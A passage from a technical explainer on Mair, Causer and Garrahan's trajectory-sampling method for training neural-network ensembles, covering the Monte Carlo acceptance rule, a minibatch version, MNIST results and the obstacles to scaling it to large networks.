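One could generate ordinary random walks and multiply each by exp(−s × summed loss), but almost all of them would have negligible weight. Mair and colleagues instead use transition path sampling, a Monte Carlo method that alters an existing trajectory. For trajectories of more than four networks, one iteration works as follows:

1. Choose one of the τ networks at random.
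2. If it has two neighbours in the sequence, propose their average plus Gaussian noise of variance a²/2 in each parameter. If it is at an end, propose its one neighbour plus noise of variance a².
3. Compute the change in loss, δL, between the old network and the proposed one.
4. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, exp(−sδL)), and otherwise keep the old network.

The proposals already have the correct probabilities for the random walk, so the Gaussian factors cancel and the acceptance test depends only on the loss. The method therefore needs no gradients.

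The more common move, called shooting, regenerates the trajectory from a chosen point to one end. Its acceptance rate falls exponentially with the number of new networks. If each new network raised sL by 2, the acceptance probability would be 0.14 for one network and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for ten. Raja and colleagues also cite slow sampling and high rejection rates as drawbacks of shooting in molecular simulations.

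For a linear perceptron, the sampled losses matched the exact averages, which are calculable because the weight is Gaussian. On a test function with two parameters, a randomly initialised trajectory contracted into a minimum. The largest test used small convolutional networks and 2,048 MNIST images, with a = 0.05 and s between 5 and 50. Larger s and longer trajectories both lowered the loss. At s = 50, an ensemble of 32 networks classified about 100% of the training images correctly.

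### Minibatches in the acceptance test

Each iteration of that method computes the loss on the whole training set, because an error in δL would change the acceptance probabilities in the Monte Carlo test, and the method would then sample from the wrong distribution. SGD can use a minibatch because an error in the gradient only adds noise to the update.

Mair, Causer and Garrahan (2023), in *Minibatch training of neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling*, adapt an earlier solution that uses the minibatch error as part of the randomness in the test. They start from a different valid rule, which accepts if −sδL + X > 0, where X is drawn from the logistic distribution. Because this distribution is close to a Gaussian, they write X as a Gaussian variable of variance 1 plus a correction. The minibatch estimate of −sδL already has an approximately Gaussian error. The algorithm enlarges the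 batch until the variance of this error is at most 1, adds Gaussian noise to bring it up to exactly 1, and then adds the correction.

A large s magnifies the error and would require very large batches, so the algorithm stops enlarging a batch once the decision is clear. Mair and colleagues also skip a check that the error is Gaussian. The samples therefore follow the intended distribution only approximately, which they consider good enough for training.

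They applied this version to all 60,000 MNIST training images, using networks with 1,906 parameters. Each proposal changed a random quarter of the parameters in one network. They trained for 4 × 10⁷ iterations and repeated this six times for each setting. Longer trajectories again had lower loss and required smaller batches to reach a given loss. The average loss fell from high to low over a limited range of s, which they say could indicate a phase transition in the space of trajectories.

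The minibatch test reduced computation about a hundredfold relative to using the full dataset, but the average batch still contained 600 images. Over 4 × 10⁷ iterations, that is about 400,000 passes through the training set for the whole ensemble, whereas SGD typically needs tens of passes to train a small network on MNIST. Neither paper compares its ensembles with networks trained by gradient descent.

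### Larger networks

An ensemble of 32 of these networks, with 1,906 parameters each, takes up only about 240 kilobytes of memory at 32-bit precision. With a billion parameters each, 32 networks would take up 128 gigabytes.

The acceptance rate is a more serious obstacle, because a random change to many parameters usually raises the loss. If changing one parameter adds 0.01 to sL on average, changing a quarter of 1,906 parameters adds 4.8. In a network with a million parameters, changing a quarter adds 2,500, and the algorithm would accept practically no proposals. Changing only about 500 parameters at a time would restore the acceptance rate, but one sweep through the network would take about 2,000 proposals, each requiring a new evaluation of the loss. SGD, by comparison, adjusts all million parameters after one backward pass. Mair and colleagues acknowledge that network size might limit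 the method, and suggest that it will be most useful for ensembles of small networks.
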